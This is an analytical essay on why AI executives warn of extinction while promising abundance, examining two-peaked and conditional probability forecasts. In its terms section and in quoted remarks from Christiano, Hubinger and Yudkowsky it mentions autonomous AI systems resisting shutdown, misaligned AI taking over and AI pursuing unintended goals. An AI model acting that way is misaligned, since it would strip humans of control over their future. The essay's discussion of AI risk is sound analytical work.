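# Two-peaked forecasts of AI's outcomes: how warnings of catastrophe and promises of abundance can both be sincere

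## The warnings, the promises and the claim that reconciles them

The heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology might end humanity, and also that it might cure most diseases, create enormous wealth and speed up science. These statements may express a single belief, that AI will probably turn out either extremely well or extremely badly, although some listeners hear a contradiction or a sales pitch.

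In a January 2023 interview with Connie Loizos of StrictlyVC, a venture-capital newsletter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described both the best and worst cases for AI. Smoking Robot's *14 Highlights From Sam Altman's Interview* reproduces his words almost verbatim. The good case, he said, is "so unbelievably good that you sound like a really crazy person" for talking about it. He imagined AI systems that would discover more in one year than humanity has in 70,000, probes going out to the whole universe, and "unbelievable abundance". The bad case, which he thought it important to mention, was "lights out for all of us". In the short term, he worried less about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil" than about somebody accidentally misusing a very powerful system.

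Altman put no numbers on any of this. Conversations about best and worst cases draw out extremes on any topic, so his answer is evidence that he took both extremes seriously, but it shows almost nothing about how likely he thought the outcomes in between were. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)*, he said in the same interview that he expected the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of mental work) to be blurry and gradual. He also considered AGI safety a special problem because the stakes are so high and irreversible situations are easy to imagine.

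### Terms

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to "permanently lose control of" superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment" (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Alignment* is getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called both "AGI" and "superintelligence" meaningless, and more like marketing terms, in a 2025 podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025).

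*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Two people who give the same number may be talking about different events. Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers both people using AI to make biological weapons and autonomous systems that resist shutdown. *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira's debate with the podcaster Prakash Narayanan, contains an extreme example. Narayanan put his p(doom) at "literally zero" but gave a 5% chance that by 2050 a silicon substrate will have replaced every human body, which many people would count as doom.

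The date in a forecast matters as much as the event. Inc. Russia reports that in September 2026 Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and stressed that these were personal estimates. Quoting only one of those figures, without its time frame, would make him sound either fairly relaxed or quite alarmed. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to predict something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is little help with a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would survive to confirm it. Tetlock's newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, therefore also covers smaller disasters and attaches dates. Its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

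In the argument about the leaders' statements, *catastrophe* means human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *Abundance* means the promised future in which most disease is cured, great wealth is widely shared and science advances much faster. *Middle outcomes* are all other futures, whether mildly good, mildly bad or mixed.

The last term is *probability distribution*. Suppose someone has a hundred tickets, each worth one percentage point of belief, and places them all along a line from the worst possible future to the best. That arrangement is the person's distribution. Someone who expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, both useful and troublesome, will put most of the tickets near the middle. A *two-peaked* (or bimodal) distribution has two separate heaps with few tickets between them.

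### The record

Amodei has made the longest series of statements that pair a hopeful forecast with a numerical estimate of the risk. At a Fortune conference in Utah in July 2023, an interviewer asked him whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reports that he replied, "My guess is that things will go really well", and added that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He told the audience not to "freak out" about the existential risk, which he placed at the far end of a period of exponential progress. He also named nearer-term problems, such as bias and misinformation, that amount to neither catastrophe nor abundance.

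By 2024 Amodei's range had widened. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column on "AI's doom or boom" gave his odds that AI could destroy humanity as 10% to 25%, and quoted what he expected otherwise: "it'll go not just fine, it'll go really, really great." In 2023 he had already guessed that things would go "really well", but that guess left room for a result that was only fine, which his later statement ruled out.

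The best-known version dates from 17 September 2025, at an Axios summit in Washington. Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive, asked Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," he answered, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". One outlet reports that he added that there was not much space in between. Neither the Axios account nor TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) includes that remark, so it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed. The two figures add up to 100%, which, taken literally, leaves no chance of a middling outcome. But people round when they talk on a stage, and Amodei may have meant only that there was a one-in-four chance of a bad outcome and that the rest were good.

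It is also unclear how severe an outcome Amodei meant by "really, really badly". Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, while TechRadar took Amodei's phrase to also cover badly misused AI and threats to societal systems. The move from "10% or 20%" in 2023 to 25% in 2025 may therefore reflect a change of mind or a change in what the number refers to.

Amodei has said that he warns about AI because the world could be so good if things go right, Fortune (2025) reported. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI would help to cure cancer and to understand the universe, then turned immediately to "these immense and grave risks", according to the Forum's transcript. His essay published the same month, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, described "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In an interview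 with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he wondered whether the distance between the good ending and "some of the subtle bad endings" might be relatively small (StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.* has the text). He compared it to eating or not eating a particular fruit in a garden, so he seems to have meant that a slight change could tip the world from one ending to the other. It is unclear whether a *subtle* bad ending would count as a catastrophe.

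Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla and SpaceX, has been pairing warnings about AI with promises for longer. In an early appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, covered in Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI*, he said that AI could be terrible or great and that humans would not control it either way. He later gave odds at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, where he said "It's most likely going to be great", with a chance "that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in Fortune.

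He returned to Rogan's show on 28 February 2025, and this time he described both peaks. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)*, a fan-site page that matches his lines to a third-party transcript, quotes him as saying that AI will be "either super awesome or super bad" and that "It's not going to be something in the middle." He thought the most likely outcome was "awesome", with "only 20 percent chance of annihilation". Nobody else in this record rules out the middle so flatly. In the same conversation, though, he worried about an all-powerful, oppressive AI that would produce "a miserable outcome". People would still be alive in that future, but if the oppression were permanent, their loss of control over their own affairs would make it a catastrophe in the sense above.

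In July 2025, after his company released its Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would most likely be good and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. He also made the promise on its own in a post he pinned to his X profile. In The Singju Post's transcript of a later conversation, the line that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis reads back to him from that post contains no percentage: "The future is going to be amazing with AI and robots".

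Late in 2024 a BBC radio presenter asked Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, whether his view of a possible AI apocalypse had changed. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he said. NDTV reported that the estimate was for human extinction within thirty years and that his previous figure was 10%. In a more recent BBC interview, Harford writes, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no AI company to promote, so he is useful evidence that a person can hold such odds without a product to sell. But his estimates cover only the warning, so they don't show that anyone holds the warning and the promise together.

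Other leaders fit the pattern more loosely. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. By the following year, according to Axios's summary, Altman's view was that AI would probably be great but that people must still take care not to destroy humanity with it.

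The most prominent statements of autumn 2026 warned of catastrophe without promising abundance. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Christiano went further in a November lecture, reported in Futurism's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026). He said the odds of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast and as easily as they could. He also put the chance that misaligned AI would disrupt his listeners' normal lives within a year at "maybe 20 percent".

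His 4% in September and that 20% two months later were estimates for different events, so they don't show that his fear had grown fivefold. The September figure was for a catastrophic loss of control. The November figure covered death and enslavement, but also "collateral damage", which might leave a listener alive in a world that recovers.

### The reconciling claim

The reconciling claim is that AI's outcomes cluster at the extremes, so that the same person can sincerely warn of catastrophe and promise abundance. In premises:

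1. The speaker gives real probability both to catastrophe and to abundance.
2. The speaker gives little probability to middle outcomes.
3. When the speaker warns, the warning reports the cluster at catastrophe; when the speaker promises, the promise reports the cluster at abundance.

Therefore the warning and the promise can both be sincere.

Musk puts the chance of annihilation at 20% and, by his account, nearly all of the remaining 80% is a "super awesome" outcome. He is describing the 20% when he calls AI an existential risk, and the 80% when he pins a post about an amazing future. The two remarks are consistent if "is going to be amazing" is shorthand for "will most likely be amazing", and conflict only if a reader takes it as a certainty.

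Premise 2 separates this from ordinary uncertainty. Many people think a new technology might go well or badly, and that isn't puzzling. The puzzle is that Musk and Amodei talk about both human extinction and a golden age, but rarely about anything milder. Someone who thought the outcomes in between were unlikely would talk that way.

The conclusion is only that the warnings and the promises can both be sincere. Someone can make two consistent statements without believing either, or can believe both and be wrong about AI.

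### What looks odd from outside

Many critics first notice the conduct of the people giving the warnings. Wilkins compares Christiano to Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2* whose work will lead to the destruction of humankind, and imagines Dyson learning this and going in to the office anyway. He argues that people who truly believed their company's products might kill everyone would spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". Musk was raising billions of dollars for his own AI company when he gave his odds in Riyadh.

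The probabilities in the warnings are also high. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe. A promise that the other nine chances were wonderful would persuade few passengers to stay on board. In partial defence, Axios says that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. That would make the figure less outrageous, but also a weaker guide to what the speaker expects.

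Scott Rosenberg, the technology editor at Axios, pointed out in the 2024 column that doomers and utopians agree on AI's gigantic power, a view that conveniently puts their own work at the centre of the universe. On his reading, the contradiction between the warnings and the promises matters less than the fact that both flatter the people who make them. Some critics go further and call the warnings marketing. Rosenberg added that technologies have tended to attract too much hype and then turn out big, but not as big as their sellers claimed. If AI follows this pattern, its outcome will fall somewhere between catastrophe and abundance.

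Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to the "binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption". She writes that it distracts the public from data centres and AI war machines while technology executives get very rich. These harms exist now and do not depend on which outcome occurs.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the same month as Christiano's lecture, and rose 17% above their offer price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) called buying them "both perverse and sensible", because if the fears are overblown the buyers will live to enjoy their profits, and if the fears are right nothing will matter anyway. The column said the experts who warn of disaster could be spectacularly wrong, exaggerating for relevance or funding, or right. If the reconciling claim holds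 for a given speaker, the fact that they also promise abundance is no longer a reason to suspect them of exaggerating, but the claim doesn't show whether they are right about AI.

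## What a two-peaked forecast is and what it is not

A surgeon might tell a patient that an operation could kill him and also that he should be hiking again by summer. The two statements are consistent if patients nearly always either die on the table or recover fully. According to the reconciling claim, some leaders of AI companies see AI in much the same way. Whether a particular leader does depends on where all of that person's hundred tickets lie, including any the person never mentions.

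### Modes and mixtures

A forecast can be drawn as a curve over the possible futures, ordered from worst to best, that is higher where the speaker thinks an outcome is more likely. A *mode* is a local peak, a point on the curve higher than those just to either side. A *bimodal* curve has two modes, which can differ in height.

A *mixture* is the result of adding simpler curves together after multiplying each by its share of the total. Suppose g(x) is the speaker's curve for the case where AI goes badly, h(x) is the curve for the case where it goes well, and p is the probability that it goes well. The overall forecast is then

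f(x) = (1 − p) · g(x) + p · h(x).

A mixture of two curves doesn't always have two peaks. Men are taller than women on average, so the heights of all adults form a mixture. But the combined curve has a single peak, because the two averages are too close compared with the spread within each sex. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) discuss this example in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*

An equal mix of two normal curves (bell curves) with the same standard deviation has two peaks if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and one peak otherwise (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017, *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*). The *standard deviation* measures a curve's width. About two-thirds of a normal curve's probability lies within one standard deviation of its centre.

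The threshold of two standard deviations comes from the way a normal curve bends. Within one standard deviation of its centre, the curve bends downward, like the top of a hill. Beyond that, it bends upward, like the foot of the hill. If the centres of two curves are three standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is 1.5 from each. Both curves bend upward there, so their sum has a dip. If the centres are only one standard deviation apart, the halfway point is 0.5 from each. Both curves bend downward there, so their sum has a peak. At exactly two, neither curve bends at the halfway point, and *Adult heights and mixture distributions* points out that the combined curve is flat on top.

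Few people who talk about AI give even odds, and uneven odds need a wider gap between the two cases to produce two peaks. According to *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, two curves of equal width produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart and their shares fall within a range that depends on the gap. At a gap of three standard deviations, according to *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023), the second peak appears only once the smaller curve has about 20% of the weight. For a 25:75 split, a formula that Améndola and colleagues report guarantees a single peak up to a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations, and solving the equation exactly shows that the second peak appears at about 2.8. So a speaker who gives 25% to a bad case and 75% to a good one, as Amodei does, could still have a single broad hump with a shoulder on the bad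 side, if the speaker's idea of each case is vague enough.

Extinction complicates this because it has no degrees. If the line measures how things go for humans, every future in which everyone is dead falls at the same point, and that point forms a peak of its own even if its probability is very low. Suppose someone gives extinction 1% and spreads the other 99% in a hump around a slightly improved version of the present. That forecast has two peaks, but the person making it mostly expects AI to have a modest effect. Two peaks are therefore not enough for the reconciling claim, which also requires them to be at catastrophe and abundance, with very little probability between them.

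### Three forecasts over five outcomes

The difference is easier to see with a few outcomes than with a smooth curve, so the table divides the line into five outcomes and gives three invented forecasts.

| Outcome | Two-peaked | Flat | Single-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Mildly bad | 3% | 20% | 20% |
| Mixed | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| Mildly good | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Abundance | 65% | 20% | 10% |
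| *The three middle outcomes together* | *10%* | *60%* | *80%* |

Anyone who holds one of these forecasts can sincerely warn that AI might end in catastrophe and also sincerely say that it might bring abundance. Even the single-peaked forecaster gives catastrophe a one-in-ten chance, which is plenty to worry about when the event is human extinction. To make both statements consistently, a person only needs to give some probability to each extreme, and can give almost any probability to the outcomes in between.

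The stronger promise "AI will probably bring abundance" would be sincere from the two-peaked forecaster, who gives abundance 65%, and insincere from the other two, who give it 20% and 10%. But a forecast of 5, 10, 10, 10 and 65%, in the order of the table, supports the promise just as well while leaving 30% for middle outcomes, so even this promise doesn't require an empty middle.

A two-peaked forecast can explain why a speaker leaves out the middle. A two-peaked forecaster who talks only about catastrophe and abundance leaves out 10% of the probability in their forecast. A flat forecaster who did the same would leave out 60%, and a single-peaked forecaster 80%, so their listeners would get quite a wrong idea of what they believed.

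A forecaster's silence about middling outcomes is only weak evidence that their forecast has two peaks. People buy fire insurance and talk to their families about fire without thinking that their house will probably burn down. Someone with a single-peaked forecast might likewise dwell on extinction and the end of disease because those outcomes matter so much, or because an interviewer asked about them.

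The average of a two-peaked forecast can also be an outcome that the forecaster thinks unlikely. If we score the outcomes 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 from worst to best, the two-peaked forecast averages 70.5, just short of "mildly good", which the forecaster gives only a 5% chance. The single-peaked forecast averages 50, which is also its most likely outcome, so that forecaster can fairly say "on average I expect a mixed result". If the two-peaked forecaster said "on average I expect things to turn out fairly well", the arithmetic would be correct, but they would be describing a future they think unlikely. Someone who planned for that average would be unprepared for both of the futures the forecaster thinks likely.

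### How the scale and the bins change the shape

The table depends on where one outcome stops and the next begins, and the choice of boundaries can create a valley or remove one. For example, a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 has only one peak. Cutting it at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 gives five bins that contain, from worst to best, about 31, 12.5, 13, 12.5 and 31% of the probability.

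That looks like a forecast of extremes only because the three middle bins are each one unit wide, while the two end bins collect everything beyond the cuts. If the cuts move out to −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5, the same curve gives about 7, 24, 38, 24 and 7%, much like the single-peaked column above, even though the person's beliefs haven't changed. With the right cuts, a normal curve can yield any five positive percentages that add up to 100. It yields 25, 3, 2, 5 and 65% if the three middle bins together span about 0.3 standard deviations.

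Questions about p(doom) offer only two options, doom and everything else. Axios reported that Amodei gave his 25% and 75% in answer to such a question. A single-peaked forecaster who gives 30% to bad outcomes, 60% to mixed ones and only 10% to abundance would give a similar answer, 30% and 70%, if mixed outcomes counted as going "well". Amodei's phrase for the 75%, "really, really well", is evidence against reading him this way, because it seems to exclude merely acceptable outcomes. But the two numbers alone can't show whether his forecast has one peak or two. A third figure, for outcomes that are neither very good nor very bad, would make this much clearer.

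Changing the scale can add peaks even without bins. For example, the formula 100 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts each score x into a percentage, squeezing very low scores towards 0% and very high scores towards 100%. It turns the earlier normal curve, with a standard deviation of 3, into a smooth curve with two peaks, one near each end, and a valley at 50%. The same happens to any normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation above about 1.4.

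The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* sketches what its author calls the standard, and extremely simplified, story on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. In that story, an incredibly powerful AI arrives fairly soon. If people have solved alignment and applied the solution, the result is close to utopia, and otherwise everyone dies. Plotted as a percentage of the future's possible value, these outcomes form one peak near 0% and another near 100%.

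The essay's author disagrees with the story itself, not just with how it is drawn, and expects the future to look more like the present, a compromise among many parties. One reason is that weaker AI systems would already have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity. Another is that AI might become superhuman at mathematics and science without becoming superhuman at everything else. The author also thinks trading with AI systems will be much easier than people often suppose. If the author is right, more of the tickets belong in the middle on any sensible scale.

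On a scale that runs up to the best possible future, middling outcomes can score near the bottom. If the best possible future includes flourishing civilisations around millions of stars, a world much like today's might score well under 1%, close to extinction. The lower peak would then include futures in which billions of people lead ordinary lives. A speaker could truthfully call that forecast two-peaked, but a listener who took the lower peak to mean death would badly misunderstand it.

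Stretching or squeezing the scale moves the peaks, but it doesn't change the probability of a named outcome. Someone who gives middle outcomes 10% gives them 10% on every scale. The second premise of the reconciling claim, that the speaker gives little probability to middle outcomes, is therefore best read as a statement about the amount of probability. That amount still depends on how the speaker defines the outcomes, because a broad enough definition of abundance would reclassify most middle outcomes as abundance without changing what the speaker expects to happen.

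### One person's beliefs and two camps of people

A group's average forecast can have two peaks even when each member's forecast has only one. Suppose half of a company's staff are pessimists who assign probabilities of 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1% to the outcomes in the order of the table, and the other half are optimists who assign the same numbers in reverse. The average forecast is 30.5, 14.5, 10, 14.5 and 30.5%, with a peak at each end.

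Such a company could publish grave warnings and glowing promises, all of them sincere, because different people wrote them. This is a good explanation of a company's mixed messages, but it can't explain why Musk or Amodei makes both statements in one conversation. The reconciling claim is about a single person who says both things.

A group's answers can also form a single peak when every member's forecast has two. If a thousand people all held the two-peaked forecast from the table and a pollster asked for their p(doom), they would all answer 25%. The chart of their answers would be a single spike, although each of them expects one extreme or the other. A chart of many people's p(doom) figures shows how much they disagree about one number, not the shape of any one person's beliefs. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* also separates the group from the individual. It describes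 the two-peaked story as one that circulates as a result of the forum's discussions, and not necessarily as the opinion of any particular thinker.

However, disagreement within a group can give one person a two-peaked forecast. If a new employee respects both the pessimists and the optimists and thinks each camp has an even chance of being right, her own forecast should be the average of theirs, with 30.5% at each end and 10% in the centre. She thinks one of two quite different accounts of AI is correct but doesn't know which, which is different from being confused or hedging. Her middle outcomes still add up to 39%, far more than the reconciling claim allows, because each camp gave them some probability. That total would be near zero only if both camps were much surer of their own extreme.

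### Great goods and great harms in the same world

The discussion so far has placed the future on a single line, where more of the good outcome means less of the bad one. But some people expect both at once. They think AI will cure terrible diseases and, in the same years and countries, throw millions out of work or help terrorists make weapons. Showing this view takes two axes, one for how much good AI does and one for how much harm. People who hold it put most of the probability in the corner where both are high.

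Amodei may hold a view of this sort. Second-hand accounts of his January 2026 interview at Davos with John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, say he placed AI's benefits and its dangers on two separate axes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) confirms that the interview took place but is about chip exports, so the wording and context of the remark are best treated as unconfirmed. In the same interview he compared selling advanced AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". That kind of danger could easily grow even while AI was curing cancer.

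Separate probabilities for goods and harms often don't show which of the two views a speaker holds. Suppose a speaker gives great goods a 70% chance and great harms a 30% chance. These numbers fit a forecast in which the two never occur together, so every future has one or the other and the forecast is as two-peaked as it could be. They also fit a forecast in which great harms occur only in worlds that also have great goods, which gives 30% to both together, 40% to goods alone and 30% to neither. Goods and harms have to overlap only when their probabilities add up to more than 100%. Someone who gives great goods 80% and great harms 50%, for example, must give at least a 30% chance to both together.

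People who hold the "both at once" view can warn and promise as sincerely as people who hold the two-peaked view, and arguably more straightforwardly, since their warnings and promises each describe part of the future they think most likely. But the "both at once" view conflicts with the second premise. A world with a cure for cancer and a man-made plague that kills millions is neither catastrophe nor abundance in the senses used here. It would probably fall in the middle of a single scale from worst to best, so a person who expects such a world gives most of the probability to middle outcomes.

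The difference affects how people might respond to the warnings. If the future is two-peaked, people who avoid catastrophe will have little left to fear. If great goods and great harms arrive together, people will face the harms even when the technology works as its makers promised, and will need to prepare for them whatever the odds of extinction.

A "both at once" future can include permanent loss of human control but not extinction, except in the weak sense that people might enjoy some years of plenty first. For example, AI systems might cure every disease, make everyone rich and advance science, but never again let humans make an important decision. That world would meet the definition of abundance and, if the loss of control is severe enough, the definition of catastrophe too. Two people could agree on every fact about it and still put it at opposite ends of the line, because they disagree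 about how much it matters that humans govern themselves.

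## Forecasts that hold only under a condition

Amodei gave odds of 25% for a bad result and 75% for a good one without stating a condition. He may have meant the odds once someone has built very powerful AI, or the overall odds, including the chance that progress stalls and nobody builds it. A forecast with two clear peaks on the first reading may have three, or only one, on the second.

### Conditional and unconditional probability

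A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true. For someone with a hundred tickets, finding it means throwing away every ticket that sits on a future where the condition fails, then asking what share of the remaining tickets shows the outcome. In symbols,

P(C | S) = P(C and S) / P(S),

where the vertical bar means "given". An *unconditional probability* counts all hundred tickets. The *law of total probability* connects the two. If S is "someone builds superintelligence" and C is "catastrophe happens", then

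P(C) = P(C | S) · P(S) + P(C | not S) · P(not S).

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence. If someone does, she holds the two-peaked forecast from the earlier table, with 25% for catastrophe, 65% for abundance and 10% for everything between. If nobody does, she expects neither extreme. Her unconditional probability of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 25% = 20%, and of abundance 0.8 × 65% = 52%. Middle outcomes get 0.8 × 10% = 8% from the worlds with superintelligence and 20% from the worlds without it, which makes 28%. That is almost three times the 10% in her conditional forecast, although she hasn't changed her mind about what superintelligence would do.

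Her 20% total leaves out catastrophes that could happen without superintelligence, such as a nuclear war or a man-made plague. If she gave worlds without superintelligence a 5% chance of catastrophe, her total would rise only to 21%.

The table shows the same forecast spread over five outcomes. Without superintelligence, the assumed chances are 50% for a mixed future, 25% for a mildly bad one and 25% for a mildly good one.

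| Outcome | If someone builds it | 80% chance that someone does | 50% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 25% | 20% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Mildly bad | 3% | 7.4% | 14% | 20.6% |
| Mixed | 2% | 11.6% | 26% | 40.4% |
| Mildly good | 5% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| Abundance | 65% | 52% | 32.5% | 13% |
| *The three middle outcomes together* | *10%* | *28%* | *55%* | *82%* |

When the chance is 80%, a low third hump appears in the centre. At 50%, catastrophe is no longer a peak at all, because a mildly bad future is likelier. At 20% there is one peak, in the middle, and the forecast could belong to someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity. Yet four people holding these four forecasts would all give the same answer if an interviewer asked them what superintelligence would do. Their beliefs are two-peaked given that the technology arrives, and for some of them that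 is the only sense in which they are two-peaked. (Some surveys tell people to assume that advanced AI exists, so the answers describe only the first column.)

The forecast also depends on the deadline. Superintelligence is at least as likely by 2060 as by 2030, so one person might use the 20% column for 2030 and the 80% column for 2060. Her 2030 forecast would give middle outcomes 82%, so the second premise of the reconciling claim would be false for it. Her 2060 forecast would give them 28%, which would bring the premise closer to true.

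### What speakers make their forecasts depend on

The best-known promise of abundance is openly conditional. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described what a world with powerful AI might look like "if everything goes right". He left aside whether and when the technology would arrive, assumed "it will come reasonably soon", and wrote about the five to ten years after that. He added in parentheses that the AI must also be aligned: "if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks".

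Amodei defines the arrival of powerful AI fairly precisely, so people could check whether it had happened. The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The condition that "everything goes right" is much looser, and his later forecasts depend on it more. He begins his section on governance by supposing that disease, poverty and inequality have all fallen, and his section on work by supposing that liberal democracy has also prevailed. He also becomes less confident as he goes on. He expects AI to speed up biology enormously, but he is only "hopeful, though not confident" about unprecedented growth in poor countries, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

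A probability shrinks quickly when conditions are stacked like this. Suppose that, given aligned and powerful AI, the medical advances have a 90% chance of happening. Suppose that if they do, there is a 60% chance that poor countries share in them and in the new wealth. Suppose also that democracy then has a 50% chance of doing well and that, if it does, people have a 60% chance of finding a decent answer to the loss of work. The chance of the complete vision is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 16%. Amodei gave no such numbers, and abundance in the sense of cured disease, shared wealth and faster science needs only the first two steps, which together have a 54% chance. But much of the remaining probability would go to middling outcomes, such as a world where most cancers are cured but most people live under dictators.

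Elsewhere in the essay he calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future, which suggests that avoiding them would be nearly enough. That seems to conflict with his doubts about democracy, unless he counts a lasting autocracy among the risks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put their condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. LessWrong's *IABIED* (2025) quotes the full thesis, which adds conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if any group makes a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and knows roughly as much about AI as people do today, every person in the world will die. They add that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it.

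They don't consider even the conditional certain. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend raising a vial of poison. The person shouting thinks the friend will very likely die if he drinks, but may also think he will probably live, because he will probably listen. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, would put "probably" before "dies" in the title, but says in his *Book Review* that he otherwise agrees.

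Several common objections to the book therefore don't contradict its thesis, as the LessWrong writer Raemon argues in *The title is reasonable*. Someone who expects researchers to get much better at looking inside AI systems and predicting what the next one will do could accept the thesis, and so could someone who expects at least one company to be careful enough to stop in time. They only doubt that anyone will build superintelligence in the way the thesis describes. Two readers who both think Yudkowsky and Soares are right could therefore put the chance of extinction at 5% and at 90%. But a person who thinks sparing humanity would take so little that even a slightly kind AI would do it does disagree with the thesis.

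The narrow condition makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful as a guide to what will happen. Raemon concedes that "current techniques" is slightly unclear, and takes it to mean systems that developers grow through opaque training and can't confidently predict. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”*, points out that developers will build superintelligence with whatever techniques they have at the time, not with today's. A probability that assumes today's techniques could therefore greatly overstate the risk, and the commenter expects people to mistake it for a forecast of where the world is now heading.

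Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book on different grounds in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, arguing that its claims can't be falsified. Part of this criticism applies to any conditional forecast. Until someone builds a superintelligence, no event can directly show that building one wouldn't kill everyone. The argument behind the forecast is easier to test, because researchers can check whether weaker systems trained in similar ways pursue goals nobody intended.

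Other warnings hold only if people fail to act. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares says of the AI companies' race to superintelligence, "If they get there, everyone dies." He also warns that, unless people mobilise quickly, it is plausible that "we won't get a chance to respond at all". The book's website has a much stronger version, that people's loved ones will very probably die "if the international community doesn't intervene".

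Unlike the title, that last warning holds only if, without intervention, someone will probably build superintelligence by methods much like today's. If the chance of that is 60%, and the chance that everyone then dies is 95%, the chance of extinction without intervention is 57%. Soares and Yudkowsky do say in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* that the field will make AI smarter than people "eventually (we don't know when)". But as Lawfare's review observes, their real focus is what might happen if engineers succeed. When the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he included the conditions about methods and understanding in his answer and limited it to building such AI "anytime soon".

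Odds with no stated condition, such as Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20%, are the hardest statements to classify. The LessWrong post on p(doom) recommends separating at least two figures. One is the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, with present techniques and conditions. The other is the chance of doom all things considered, which also depends on how competently humanity behaves before then. Someone who thinks the technology is deadly but that governments will stop it would give a high first figure and a low second one, and might truthfully give either when an interviewer asked for a single number.

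### Why the conditional reading reconciles too easily

Take the pair "abundance if people solve AI safety" and "catastrophe if they don't". Let s be the probability that people solve it, and suppose for simplicity that superintelligence is certain to arrive. If both statements hold without exception, then

P(abundance) = s and P(catastrophe) = 1 − s.

Both sentences are compatible with any value of s. A person who puts the chance of success at 1% can say them, and so can a person who puts it at 99%. Similarly, a gardener can say that his tomatoes will thrive if he waters them and die if he doesn't, without saying which he expects.

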